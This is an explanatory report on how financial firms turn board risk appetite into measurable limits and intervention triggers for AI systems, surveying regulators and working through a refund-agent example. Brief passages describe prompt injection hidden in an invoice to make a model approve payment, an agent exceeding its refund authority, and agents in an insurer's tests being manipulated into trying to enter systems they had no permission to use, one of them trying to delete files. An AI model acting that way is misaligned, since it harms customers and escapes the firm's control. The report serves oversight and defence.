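# Risk appetite and intervention triggers for AI systems

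## What is risk appetite, and when has an AI system stopped operating as intended?

Risk appetite is the types and amount of risk that an organisation's board is willing to accept in pursuit of its aims. A trigger is a condition set in advance that, once met, requires a named person or mechanism to take a stated action. Banks have long used both to govern lending and trading. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score loan applications, sort insurance claims, answer customers or make payments now also have to decide in advance how much may go wrong and when people step in.

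Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee financial firms, have begun to ask for intervention triggers. In its letter to industry on AI (2026), the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which oversees the country's banks, insurers and pension funds, told boards to have clearly defined triggers for when AI is "not operating as expected". To set such triggers, a firm has to turn its board's willingness to take risk into something that a duty manager or a piece of code can act on, and somebody has to say beforehand how the AI is expected to operate.

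### From appetite to trigger

For example, some of a bank's small-business borrowers will default, and the bank could avoid all losses only by making no loans. Its board might therefore state that it accepts moderate credit losses in return for growth in this market. This is the bank's risk appetite, but it gives a loan officer very little guidance.

So management sets a risk tolerance, which is the measurable variation around the appetite that the organisation will accept before it must act. The bank expects to lose 1% of the value of its small-business loans in a year and will accept up to 1.5%. From the tolerance it derives limits. A limit is a number or rule for one system or activity that the firm must not breach. For loans to restaurants, which are risky, the limit is annual losses of 2.5%. Losses often appear a year or more after the loan, so the bank also needs a risk indicator, a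 quantity it measures regularly to show how close a system or activity is to its limit. Here the indicator is the share of restaurant borrowers more than 30 days behind on their payments. The trigger ties that indicator to an action. If the share stays above 4% for two weeks, the head of small-business lending stops new loans to restaurants by the end of the next working day.

The bank bases the trigger on late payments because it will have paid out the money long before losses reach 2.5%. But some late payers catch up, so the earlier warning can be a false alarm, meaning that the trigger fires while the system is operating within its limit. When that happens, the bank turns away good customers.

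*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), moves from broad to specific in the same way. In one hypothetical example, a retailer's leaders want as little disruption as possible to customer-facing websites, and the matching tolerance lets regional managers permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. In another, a university accepts the loss or theft of up to 10% of students' laptops, but only if it bars sensitive data from them. The university's approach of setting a generous limit for the lesser harm and prohibiting the greater one outright also suits AI systems well.

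Writers on risk define these words differently, especially "tolerance". APRA's *CPG 220 Risk Management* (2018), a guide for the firms it oversees, bases tolerances on the maximum level of acceptable risk, so a tolerance is a ceiling. NIST uses a US government definition, an acceptable level of variance in performance, which is closer to a band. The difference matters more for AI than for loan losses, because a fraud model that suddenly flags nobody is as suspicious as one that flags everybody, and a ceiling on flags would detect only the second problem.

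"Trigger" also has a weaker and a stronger sense. APRA's guide describes tolerances as possible triggers for *considering* whether action is necessary. This report uses the stronger sense, in which someone has already decided what action to take. If people only have a duty to consider acting, they must decide under pressure while the system keeps running. Companies that build the most capable AI models have their own trigger, the capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which its developer has committed to added safeguards or a halt.

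### Where the framework comes from, and who does what

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, reported in 2011 that firms had not yet widely adopted risk appetite frameworks that they and their supervisors could measure and act on. A peer review in early 2013 led the FSB to write common definitions, which it published in *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). The document is mainly for very large financial institutions, though smaller ones may apply it proportionately. The FSB noticed the confusion over "tolerance" and dropped the word, keeping only "risk appetite" and "risk limits".

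In the FSB's scheme, a firm's risk appetite falls within its *risk capacity*, the most risk it can take on before it breaches its capital and liquidity needs, its obligations to customers or the constraints of its operating environment. The operating environment includes technical infrastructure and expertise, so a bank with ample capital but no staff who can evaluate a language model has little capacity for the risks of language models, however much risk its board wants to take. The Basel Committee, which sets global standards for banks, later adopted the FSB's definition of appetite and added that the bank decides it in advance. A board that states its appetite only after an incident is describing the risk the bank took, not setting a limit on it.

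Under FSB guidance, limits should also be measurable, regularly monitored and unambiguous, and a firm should not simply copy its peers or default to the regulator's own numbers. The firm should use qualitative assessment to measure risks that are hard to quantify, such as reputational risk. The FSB also wants measures of loss that firms can add up across business lines and break down again. Firms can do this with monetary losses, but it is much less clear how to add a wrongly refused loan to a leaked medical record. Anyone who applies the framework to AI faces this problem early.

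*Acting under uncertainty*, by Zamil and Balan, lists three parts of a risk appetite framework: a statement of appetite, measurable indicators and governance arrangements. The governance arrangements set out who may set a limit, who monitors it and who checks that monitoring. Under the FSB's principles, the board approves the appetite statement, and the chief executive, with the heads of risk and finance, turns it into limits for each business. The FSB observed that boards that approve the statement tend to understand it better than boards that only receive or note it. It suggests that supervisors read board minutes to see whether directors did more than rubber-stamp the statement.

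Below the board, most financial firms divide the work into *three lines*. APRA describes the model in these terms:

- The first line is business management, which owns the risk and handles it day to day. For a credit-scoring model, that means the lending department.
- The second line is the risk function, independent of the business, which monitors, challenges and can escalate to the board. The chief risk officer sits here.
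- The third line is usually internal audit. It gives the board independent assurance at least once a year that the firm complies with its framework and that the framework works.

The separation exists because a head of lending who is paid for growth should not be the only person watching the loss limit. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published a revised version of the model on 8 July 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the revision keeps the core structure and says more about accountability and coordination. This structure does not guarantee that anyone acts, and APRA warns that risk indicators that stay "red" for long periods may point to complacency or a lack of funding.

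### Impact tolerance

Risk appetite takes into account both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, while an impact tolerance leaves out likelihood. The tolerance is the longest or most severe disruption to an important service that an organisation has decided it can bear. UK banks and insurers must set one for every important business service. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Impact tolerances* requires each tolerance to include a time limit, such as 24 hours or the end of the day. Firms must assume the disruption has already happened and ignore its cause. If a bank judges that five days without a service would endanger the UK's financial stability, it keeps the tolerance within five days.

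In a severe disruption, a firm will probably exceed its risk appetite but may stay within its impact tolerance, according to the PRA's *The relationship between operational resilience and operational risk policy* (2022). One service may also have two impact tolerances. *Operational resilience* (2021), a joint paper by the Bank of England, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explains that the PRA's tolerance covers risks to the firm and the financial system, while the FCA's also covers intolerable harm to any of the firm's clients.

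For AI, impact tolerance matters most when a system is stopped. A kill switch immediately stops a system or cuts off its ability to act. If a bank uses one on the model that screens its payments, the stop itself causes a disruption, and the bank must have a fallback (the process, simpler model or staff that takes over) running before the impact tolerance expires. The disruption is not a reason to leave a bad system on. The PRA accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot vouch for the underlying data. An AI system that keeps running but gives wrong answers looks very similar. Impact tolerance fits this case awkwardly, because the service is still up and a measure based on hours of interruption may never record any.

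### What "as intended" means

The intended operation of an AI system is its documented purpose, permitted uses, authority and performance range. Suppose an insurer uses a model to pick out claims for human investigation, and the share it picks rises from 6% in March to 11% in June. Fraud could have risen or the model could be faulty, and the insurer can't tell which from the percentages alone. If the insurer never wrote down what it expected, a manager who likes the model will usually find a harmless explanation. If it had documented a range of 4% to 8%, the 11% would have been a departure from intended operation on the day it appeared, whatever the cause. A departure is a reason to examine the model, but it does not prove a fault.

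The other entries also help show when the system has departed from what was intended. The purpose might be to find claims that deserve a closer look, the permitted use might be motor claims only, and the authority might extend to sending a claim to an investigator but not to delaying payment. Without a list of permitted uses, the health-insurance team could start using the model and it would look like initiative rather than a departure. The record also has to be written before trouble begins, since anyone who sets a range afterwards already knows whether the system's behaviour will fall inside it.

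An acceptable range is harder to define for open-ended tools. A firm can state one fairly exactly for a fraud model, but a general writing assistant has no single correct output, so the firm has to use a proxy, such as the share of sampled answers that a reviewer marks as wrong.

### Five ways to depart from it

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that can degrade its performance. For example, suppose a lender trains a model on data from years of low interest rates. When rates rise, a household with the same income and debts becomes more likely to default, but the unchanged model gives it the same score.

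A supplier can change the model without telling its customers. For example, a bank might use an outside company's language model to summarise complaints. If the company switches to a newer version overnight, the summaries could become shorter and start to leave out a customer's financial hardship. APRA found limited evidence of contract terms that dealt with model updates.

The most familiar way an AI system stops operating as intended is through a sudden technical fault. For example, a data feed breaks and every applicant's income arrives as zero, but the model keeps producing scores.

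Misuse comes from people inside or outside the firm. For example, an employee might let a drafting tool decide a claim. A fraudster might hide instructions in an invoice to make the model reading it approve payment, an attack known as prompt injection.

The last departure can happen only with an AI agent, a system that takes actions through other software, such as making payments or changing records, as well as producing text or scores. Suppose an agent is allowed to refund up to $200, and it issues five refunds of $180 to a customer who is owed $900. Each refund is under the cap, so whether the agent has exceeded its authority depends on whether the firm wrote the cap per payment or per customer. Many people would think of that difference only afterwards.

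These departures can overlap; for example, a hidden instruction may push an agent past its authority. Telling them apart still matters because the remedies differ. Rollback, returning to an earlier version of a system, can undo a supplier's change if the supplier still offers the old version. It is usually useless against drift, because the earlier version was designed for even older conditions.

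In all five cases, the behaviour no longer matches the record, or the conditions behind the record no longer hold. A system built for the wrong aim is a different problem. Suppose a lender builds a model to recover the most money per phone call to customers in arrears. Elderly people who live alone pay soonest when called repeatedly, so the model directs calls to them. It stays within its performance range, permitted use and authority, so no trigger based on those will fire. Rolling back to an earlier version would not help, because that version would pursue the same aim. Only the people who own the model's purpose can correct it. Complaints might reveal the problem, because they measure something the model was not built to improve.

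That lender may well be outside its risk appetite, too. The FSB wants appetite statements to cover conduct risk, which includes harm from the way a firm treats its customers. So a system can operate as intended and still take risks that the board never accepted, and a firm that watches only for malfunctions will miss them.

### Why older software controls struggle

Controls for ordinary software centre on the release. Engineers test a version, a manager approves it, and the firm assumes it will behave the same way until the next release. Several parts of this process are less reliable for AI systems.

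The outputs of AI systems are probabilistic. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and even a model that always repeats itself is right only some of the time. Passing one test therefore establishes little. Suppose 2% of a system's answers are wrong and the errors are independent. A reviewer who checks 50 answers has a 36% chance of finding no errors (0.98^50). If the error rate doubles to 4%, the chance of finding none is still 13%. APRA found firms relying on samples and point-in-time checks, which it considers ill suited to models that "learn, adapt and degrade over time".

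A wrong answer also raises no error message. When ordinary software fails, it often crashes or logs an error, and monitoring tools check for those signs. The model that received zero for every income still returned well-formed scores on time, so a tool that measures only uptime and response speed would not have detected the problem.

An AI system's behaviour can also change when the firm using it has released nothing, because of drift or a supplier's update. Neither triggers a control that starts with the firm's own release. Banks have some experience with this, since their statistical credit-scoring models drifted well before language models existed. It is harder for teams that manage AI like any other purchased software. NIST argues that the variability and unpredictability of AI systems make monitoring after deployment crucial. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops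 with practitioners in 2025 to identify the obstacles to such monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues) catalogues the gaps, barriers and open questions.

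## What do regulators expect of organisations that use AI?

Most financial authorities explain how existing rules apply to AI rather than writing new ones. They do this in letters, slides, guidelines and notes for their own examiners. A bank that works in several countries therefore has to find out what each authority expects and what will happen if it doesn't meet those expectations.

### How binding the expectations are

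APRA's call for triggers followed a review in late 2025 of how a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds were using AI. On 30 April 2026, APRA wrote to every firm it regulates, setting out the weaknesses it had found and the minimum it expects of boards. The letter adds no new rules, but APRA's existing standards on risk and resilience are binding and already apply to AI. If a firm fails to control its AI risks in proportion to its size and complexity, APRA says it will take stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, pursue enforcement.

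The tone in the UK is milder. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for a discussion with banks that October, mostly covers what firms "could" do or "should consider". The slides build on a more authoritative document, SS1/23, which sets out the PRA's principles for managing *model risk*, the risk of harm from decisions that rely on a wrong or misused model. The principles cover AI models as well as older kinds, but the PRA asked the banks whether they are sufficient for AI, so it had not settled that question.

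The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on the responsible use of AI in October 2026 and is phasing them in. According to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for 'responsible use' of AI* (2026), published on 7 October, MAS accepts that firms will take different approaches, in proportion to their risk profiles. Departing from MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS considers a firm's observance of them when assessing how risky the firm is.

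The FSB has no power over firms. It published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as a consultation on 10 June and described its 12 practices as a menu, not an international standard. The final report came out on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the practices remain voluntary and that the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors anyway. This seems right, since the FSB's members are the authorities that supervise firms.

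Outside finance, the EU's AI Act is the main binding law. Its strictest duties for users apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Article 14 covers how developers design such systems, and Article 26 covers the organisations that use them. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

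NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and applies to any organisation. In July 2025 the White House called for a revision that would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Removing them would not affect the framework's advice on risk tolerance or switching systems off, and the FSB's June consultation still cited the 2023 edition.

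### The US gap, and a framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, highlights the sentence that caused the most trouble, which excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

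As a result, a bank had up-to-date federal principles for the kind of credit-scoring model it had run for decades, but none for an AI agent that could move money. In the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC (2026) said the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including those newer types. Examiners were reportedly asking banks about kill switches by June, without waiting for the answers.

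The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026, when it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. In a footnote, the OCC explains that its term covers the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and cites an executive order that the Federal Register published on 2 October 2026. This is broader than the usual meaning of "superintelligence", which is AI that far exceeds human ability. Even an ordinary fraud-scoring model counts as Super Intelligence, or SI. This section calls the same systems AI.

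In the same document, the OCC notes that the April principles still apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is more relevant to those that are. The framework has almost no legal force. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks need not use it to assess themselves, and almost every suggestion in it is qualified with "may" or "could". Still, examiners are likely to ask about the sixteen topics it lists, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) advises the law firm's clients to read it as an indication of what examiners may consider.

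The OCC's central idea is that controls should grow with the consequences of failure. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Many firms sort AI systems by how advanced the technology is, so they would give the agent less attention than the drafting tool.

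### What boards have to decide

APRA found that boards were keen on what AI could do for productivity and customers, but many were still developing the technical knowledge to challenge management about the risks. They relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations and summaries, and gave too little attention to AI's unpredictable behaviour or its effect on critical operations. A director who knows a system mainly from the company selling it is badly placed to judge how much error the firm should accept. APRA therefore asks boards to know enough to challenge management, and to oversee an AI strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite and tolerances.

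The FSB gives more detail on what the board should write down. It says directors and senior managers should set clear boundaries for AI by considering its risks whenever they set or review the firm's risk appetite and tolerance. The boundaries can include bans, for example on fully automated decisions in critical business areas. When setting them, the board considers how much autonomy a system has, what it could do to customers, what the law requires, and how far the firm depends on particular data or suppliers. The FSB has also brought back the word "tolerance", which it dropped in 2013, and now uses it for the boundaries of specific risks that a firm can take or withstand. This meaning is closer to APRA's ceiling than to NIST's band.

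A ban in a risk appetite statement works only if the firm enforces it, and firms with the same wording may enforce it differently. APRA found staff using AI tools outside the approved controls, and in many cases their firms relied on written policy or later detection rather than a technical block. By contrast, the FSB describes institutions that restrict staff to specified tools, available only through prescribed platforms.

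The board also needs to know which AI systems the firm has. The PRA found that banks' model inventories did not always match their policies. For example, a policy might say that every AI model counts as at least medium complexity, while the inventory lists some as low. The PRA links such errors to an incomplete view of total model risk and an underdeveloped appetite for that risk. It adds that a model that looks minor on its own may matter more if the bank uses the same technique across several countries or portfolios.

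Organisations that use AI agents need to record more than a list of models. Some banks in the FSB's case studies also record which tools an agent can reach and what guardrails constrain it. A few of the more mature banks "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries, so that other teams can reuse it without expanding its authority. The FSB separates an AI use's *materiality* (its importance to the firm's survival, critical operations and legal duties) from its *risk* (the harm it could cause). For example, an agent doing an unimportant clerical task may have access to a large amount of sensitive data, but a board that sees only the systems most important to the business will not see that agent.

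The PRA's most direct advice about risk appetite is that a bank should express it before deploying an AI model, which makes the bank less likely to deploy one that exceeds it. This is partly because AI models are harder to interpret than traditional ones. Incentives also change after deployment. Once a model has cut costs for a year, the people who run it have a budget and a reputation tied to it, and they will argue for a limit that it already meets.

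### When people have to step in

APRA wants triggers "aligned to resilience objectives" so that a firm can act in time when its AI is not operating as expected. The letter does not explain the phrase, but it probably means that a trigger should fire early enough for the firm to meet its recovery deadline. Suppose a bank has decided that payment screening must be working again within four hours of a failure, and its fallback takes 90 minutes to start. The bank then has two and a half hours to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the model. If it updates its risk indicator only once a day, it will probably miss the deadline wherever it sets the trigger.

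APRA also expects a credible fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation. Its findings suggest that many firms are not yet close to meeting this expectation. Few had continuous validation or monitoring that would detect drift, bias or a broken control promptly, and controls over changing and retiring AI systems were weak. Triggers depend on current measurements, so these firms need to improve their monitoring before they refine their triggers.

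The PRA suggests that triggers be "clear, quantitative, and measurable" and explicitly linked to the bank's risk appetite. When a trigger is met, the bank *revalidates* the model, meaning that people independent of its developers check again whether it is fit for its purpose. This is milder than switching the model off and suits a gradual decline in performance.

The banks that the PRA looked at generally monitored their riskier models more often, but their policies mostly contained no quantitative limits. The PRA thinks that checks every six months may be too infrequent for a model that keeps adjusting itself to new data. Suppose a lender's model makes 400 decisions each working day, and its error rate rises from 2% to 4% the day after a review. By the next review, about 125 working days later, it will have made 50,000 decisions, with about 1,000 more errors than at the old rate.

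Small changes can also add up. A self-adjusting fraud model might start by flagging 6% of payments, with that share falling by 0.1 percentage points after each weekly update. After six months it would flag 3.4%, but a bank that reviews only changes of a full point or more would not have reviewed any of the updates. The PRA recommends tracking the cumulative effect of changes that are too small to count on their own.

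For a sudden collapse, the PRA suggests that banks consider approving fallback models in advance, or *challenger* models, which are kept as rivals to the main one. It reserves kill switches for use "in extremis". This order makes sense because a bank with only a kill switch would have to either keep using the failing model or stop making decisions. Drift can degrade even a model that passed every sensible test, so better testing will not remove the need for triggers. The PRA's slides describe performance degradation as a consequence of poor testing during development, which is therefore doubtful. Poor testing is one cause, though, and the PRA rightly points out that developers often test on clean data and then deploy into much messier conditions.

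Under the OCC's suggestions, as Morrison Foerster summarises them, a bank may document before deployment what an AI system should and should not do, which data it can access, what actions it can take, and which circumstances may call for human review or suspension. If the system's purpose and the conditions for suspension are in the same document, anyone who changes the purpose will also have to look at the conditions. The OCC also wants monitoring to cover rare events that could do serious harm, as well as average performance. For example, a payments agent that is right 99.9% of the time may still send a very large sum to a criminal.

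The framework also covers outside AI agents that deal with the bank through its own channels, such as an agent that a customer has told to move savings. A bank cannot roll back or retrain these agents and can only refuse their requests or limit what they can do, so it needs different actions ready for them than for its own agents.

Among these texts, only the EU's AI Act puts an intervention duty directly into law. Under Article 26, an organisation using a high-risk system must monitor it and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The action is fixed in advance, but whether there is "reason" to take it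 is a matter of judgement on which two careful firms could disagree. Article 14 requires the developer to provide a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

The Act treats financial institutions, such as banks and insurers, as meeting their monitoring duty under Article 26 if they follow the governance rules in EU financial services law. A bank with a credit-scoring model therefore relies on its financial supervisor for much of the detail about how to monitor it.

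In its framework, NIST asks organisations to determine and document their own risk tolerance, which it does not set for them. It also asks them to put mechanisms in place, and assign responsibilities, for overriding, disengaging or deactivating a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use.

### Does AI need its own risk appetite?

Regulators seem to disagree on whether AI needs its own risk appetite. The OCC says banks do not need to define a separate one, and it tells examiners not to treat AI as a distinct category of risk. The PRA asks for an appetite for model risk, which covers AI models among others. APRA expects firms to manage AI through their existing appetite and tolerance settings, but criticises them for treating AI as "just another technology".

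The argument for the OCC's position is that a bank already has a risk appetite for the harms an AI system can cause, such as a bad loan, a breach of consumer law or a failed payment. If the board adds a separate limit for "AI risk", the same bad loan may count twice. The limit could also lead the bank to a worse choice. Suppose an AI model misses half as many frauds as the rules it would replace. A manager with a tight AI limit and a loose fraud limit might keep the old rules, although customers would lose more money. The FSB also notes that a firm that does not adopt AI may be less able to control risks such as fraud.

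The PRA's approach makes sense because credit losses appear too late to warn of a faulty model. A limit on model risk lets the board restrict how much the bank relies on models it cannot properly check. Banks often use techniques such as SHAP and LIME to estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, but PRA researchers found that these can give distorted rankings when inputs are correlated, as income and house value usually are. If the tools for explaining a model can mislead, a bank has reason to limit its use of that model before any loss appears.

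A model risk appetite fits AI agents less well, because an agent can do harm without making a prediction error. DIGIT describes a case study from the FSB's report in which a large life insurer found during testing that its AI agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The useful limits for agents are on what they can access and do, and a bank that considers only model accuracy may not set them.

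An advantage of APRA's position is that it will not go out of date. Its framework is technology-neutral, so it does not depend on a definition of AI, and the head of lending remains responsible for bad loans whether software or a person approved them. APRA objects to treating AI as "just another technology" because firms then overlook what is different about it, including behaviour that adapts, built-in bias, and new risks to privacy and data. The weakness of this approach is that a firm can appear to follow it by adding one sentence stating that its operational risk appetite covers AI. APRA's review points to this problem, since most firms recognised that existing standards apply to AI but few had put that into practice.

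The regulators' positions are closer than they look. The OCC neither requires nor discourages a separate risk appetite, and Morrison Foerster notes that under the framework a board "may establish an SI risk appetite". Skadden reads the FSB's first practice as advice to define a risk appetite for AI, but adds that firms can often extend their existing frameworks. A bank with offices in London and New York can set a model risk appetite to meet the PRA's expectations without conflicting with the OCC's.

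The strongest reason to look at AI across the whole firm is that several systems can fail together. APRA found some firms heavily dependent on one supplier for many AI uses. If that supplier changes its model, a bank's complaint summaries, claims handling and loan processing could all get slightly worse on the same day, while each stays within its own limit. The OCC does not ask banks to aggregate AI risk, and it would be hard to say what the total measured. But a bank could limit how many of its critical operations depend on any one model supplier, and include that limit in its existing operational risk appetite.

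An appetite statement probably doesn't need a separate heading for AI, but it does need explicit limits for important AI systems. A board can check whether it has them by picking one system, imagining a plausible failure, and asking which line of the statement that failure would breach. If the board can't find one, the statement is too general for AI.

### How specific should the expectations be?

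The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large financial firms, broadly supported the practices in the FSB's consultation but asked the FSB to ensure that supervisors would not turn them into prescriptive requirements (GFMA, 2026). It wanted the FSB to present dedicated inventory software, detailed documentation and named cybersecurity frameworks only as examples. It also objected to wording that might require human oversight of every use of AI. It argued that automated alerts and comparison with other models may work better for low-risk internal tools than manual reviews that add nothing.

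Some of this is persuasive. A single permitted error rate would make little sense for both a fraud model and a writing assistant, and any number set in 2026 could be out of date within a year. The FSB warned firms in 2013 against defaulting to a regulator's numbers. GFMA also says its members already face conflicting rules, even on basic definitions. Reconciling them takes effort that global firms could have put into controlling their systems.

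US policy is moving towards the industry's position. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that in a speech on 7 July Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favoured lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI. Bowman also chairs the FSB committee to which GFMA addressed its letter.

Advocacy groups such as Better Markets, which campaigns for tougher financial regulation in the US, want firmer rules. The argument for such rules is that a firm that chooses its own trigger will tend to set it too loosely, because the firm bears the burden of every false alarm while much of the harm from a late alarm falls on customers. Supervisors also find it hard to enforce a standard like "effective oversight", since firms can claim that almost any arrangement meets it.

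The supervisors' findings support this side to some extent. More than a year after its principles for model risk took effect, the PRA found that banks' monitoring policies broadly lacked quantitative limits. APRA, which also relies on principles, found little continuous monitoring. Neither finding proves that detailed rules would have done better, since firms might have complied on paper and changed little. But they show that by late 2025 general principles had not led many firms to write down the numbers a trigger depends on.

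GFMA wants more detail when its members are the customers. It complains that AI suppliers know far more about their models than the firms that buy them, and that firms often lack the bargaining power to get better contract terms. It asks the FSB to encourage suppliers to provide standard documents about their models and timely notice of material changes. Banks need this information to set intervention triggers for supplier updates. The request is awkward, though, because the industry resists standard documentation for itself.

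Supervisors could ask firms to record triggers in a specific form but let them choose the values and defend them. For each AI system whose failure would do serious harm, a firm would record an indicator, the value at which it acts, who acts, what they do and by when. The PRA's wording about quantitative triggers comes closest to this, though it covers only revalidation and remains a suggestion. GFMA's point about proportion still holds for the many minor tools, where the errors prevented would not justify the effort of keeping such a record.

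## How does a board's statement become a limit for one AI system?

Supervisors ask firms for measurable limits but mostly leave them to work out the numbers. A firm can set a limit in five steps. It lists the harms a system could cause, chooses a unit for each, gives the system a share of the organisation's tolerance, converts that share into a rate per decision, and sets a warning level below the limit.

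Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to decide whether to refund customers' fees and disputed card payments. The agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and normally gets about 1% of them wrong. The average error costs $40, counting the money wrongly paid or withheld and the staff time needed to fix it.

### Listing the harms and choosing units

The list works best when it uses the board's existing risk categories. AI Forum New Zealand's *Align with Organisational Risk Appetite*, a guide for organisations adopting AI, recommends mapping AI risks to existing domains such as legal, reputational and privacy risk. For example, the refund team can list "pays a refund for a purchase that never happened", which falls under the bank's existing tolerance for operational losses, instead of "hallucination", for which the board's statement sets no tolerance.

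Each harm then needs a unit in which the bank can count it. For the refund agent, the list might look like this:

| What could go wrong | Unit | Form of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays refunds that customers are not owed, or refuses refunds that they are owed | Errors per 100 decisions | Maximum rate |
| Its errors fall mostly on one group of customers | Errors per 100 decisions in that group | Maximum rate for the group |
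| It pays one enormous refund | Dollars per refund | Cap enforced by software |
| It shows one customer's details to another | Incidents | Action after every incident |
| It stops working | Hours | Impact tolerance |

The top row counts wrong refusals as well as wrong payments, because an agent that refused everybody would look best if the bank counted only its own losses.

A separate limit on privacy leaks prevents the bank from offsetting them with savings elsewhere. If the bank instead assigned a dollar amount to each leak and added it to the other losses, the board would have a single total, but an agent that saved $1 million on refunds could cause more leaks and still stay within the limit.

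### From a yearly tolerance to an error rate

Suppose the board will tolerate $12 million a year in operational losses from retail banking. Management allots $7 million to existing processes and $3 million to the refund agent, and reserves $2 million for unforeseen losses. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* makes senior leaders responsible for setting appetite and tolerance levels. Someone at that level should probably also decide how to divide the total, because every business head has a reason to ask for a larger share.

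Spread over 365 days, $3 million is about $8,219 a day. At $40 per error, that covers about 205 errors a day, or 2.05% of 10,000 decisions. The bank rounds down and sets the limit at a 2% error rate. Errors at that rate would cost $2.92 million a year, compared with $1.46 million at the normal rate of 1%.

The bank sets the warning level at 1.5%, which has to leave people enough time to act before the error rate reaches 2%. If the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, they have five weeks. If they need two weeks to find and correct the cause, a warning at 1.5% is early enough, but one at 1.9% would be too late. A sudden fault could push the rate past both levels within an hour, so a warning level would help little in that case.

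These levels divide the agent's results into three ranges, much as the FSB described in its June consultation. The FSB wants firms to specify which results are acceptable, which need investigation and which indicate a serious problem, preferably before the system produces any. It acknowledges that this is harder for agents, because a firm has to judge the steps an agent took as well as the outcome. For example, the refund agent might arrive at the right refund after reading medical bills it didn't need to open.

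The 2% limit is only as good as the assumptions behind it:

limit = yearly tolerance ÷ (365 × decisions per day × cost per error)

If the agent handles 15,000 requests a day, an error rate of 2% would cost $4.38 million a year. The bank would be well over its $3 million tolerance without breaching its limit. To stay within tolerance, it would have to cut the limit to 1.37%, which is below the old warning level. The same thing happens if volume stays the same but the average error costs $60. The bank should therefore record the assumed volume and cost per error beside the limit, and recalculate the limit when either changes. It could also add a cap of 205 errors a day, which would not need to change with volume.

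### What firms have published

Singapore has produced detailed guidance on the process around these calculations. On 20 March 2026, MAS announced a toolkit built around an operational handbook. The toolkit came from Project MindForge, an MAS-led industry project involving 24 institutions, including DBS, HSBC, BlackRock and Google Cloud, according to Fintech News Singapore. The handbook's four parts cover oversight, risk management, controls over the life of a system, and the skills and infrastructure a firm needs, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). Yeo's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies* (2026) reports that a supplement contains case studies of what firms learned, including some from DBS.

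The part on risk management matters most for setting limits. It covers finding out where the firm uses AI, assessing how much each use could matter, and keeping an inventory. A firm has to do these things before it can divide its risk tolerance among its AI systems, because it cannot assign a share to a system it has not listed.

An industry handbook can't supply the limits. The refund agent's 2% limit depends on one bank's volumes, costs and tolerance, so a bank with half the volume could accept twice the rate. According to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*, an earlier MindForge handbook for executives contains 17 considerations and emphasises that a firm's governance measures should grow with its AI risk, given its business, scale of AI use and risk appetite.

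Firms in Singapore have some time to work out their numerical limits. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in a database of regulations, gives 7 October 2027 as the start date for MAS's expectations on oversight and risk management systems. The expectations on controls over an AI system's life start a year later.

Choosing units may take much of that time. Some of the large financial groups in the FSB's case studies set concrete targets for AI adoption, covering productivity, cost and staff capacity, but admitted that suitable measures were hard to find. These targets were for benefits, which firms have a strong incentive to measure. Harms to customers are likely to be harder to measure because many customers never report them.

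### Groups that an average hides

An error rate of 1% is an average over all customers. Suppose 5% of the bank's customers write to the agent in a second language, and the agent gets 6% of their requests wrong. That is 30 errors a day in 500 decisions. If the agent makes 70 errors in the other 9,500 decisions, a rate of about 0.7%, the overall rate is still 1%. The bank's main indicator looks normal even though the error rate for second-language customers is about eight times the rate for everyone else.

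The 2% limit offers this group very little protection. If the agent made no mistakes with anyone else, it could get 40% of the group's requests wrong before the overall rate passed 2%.

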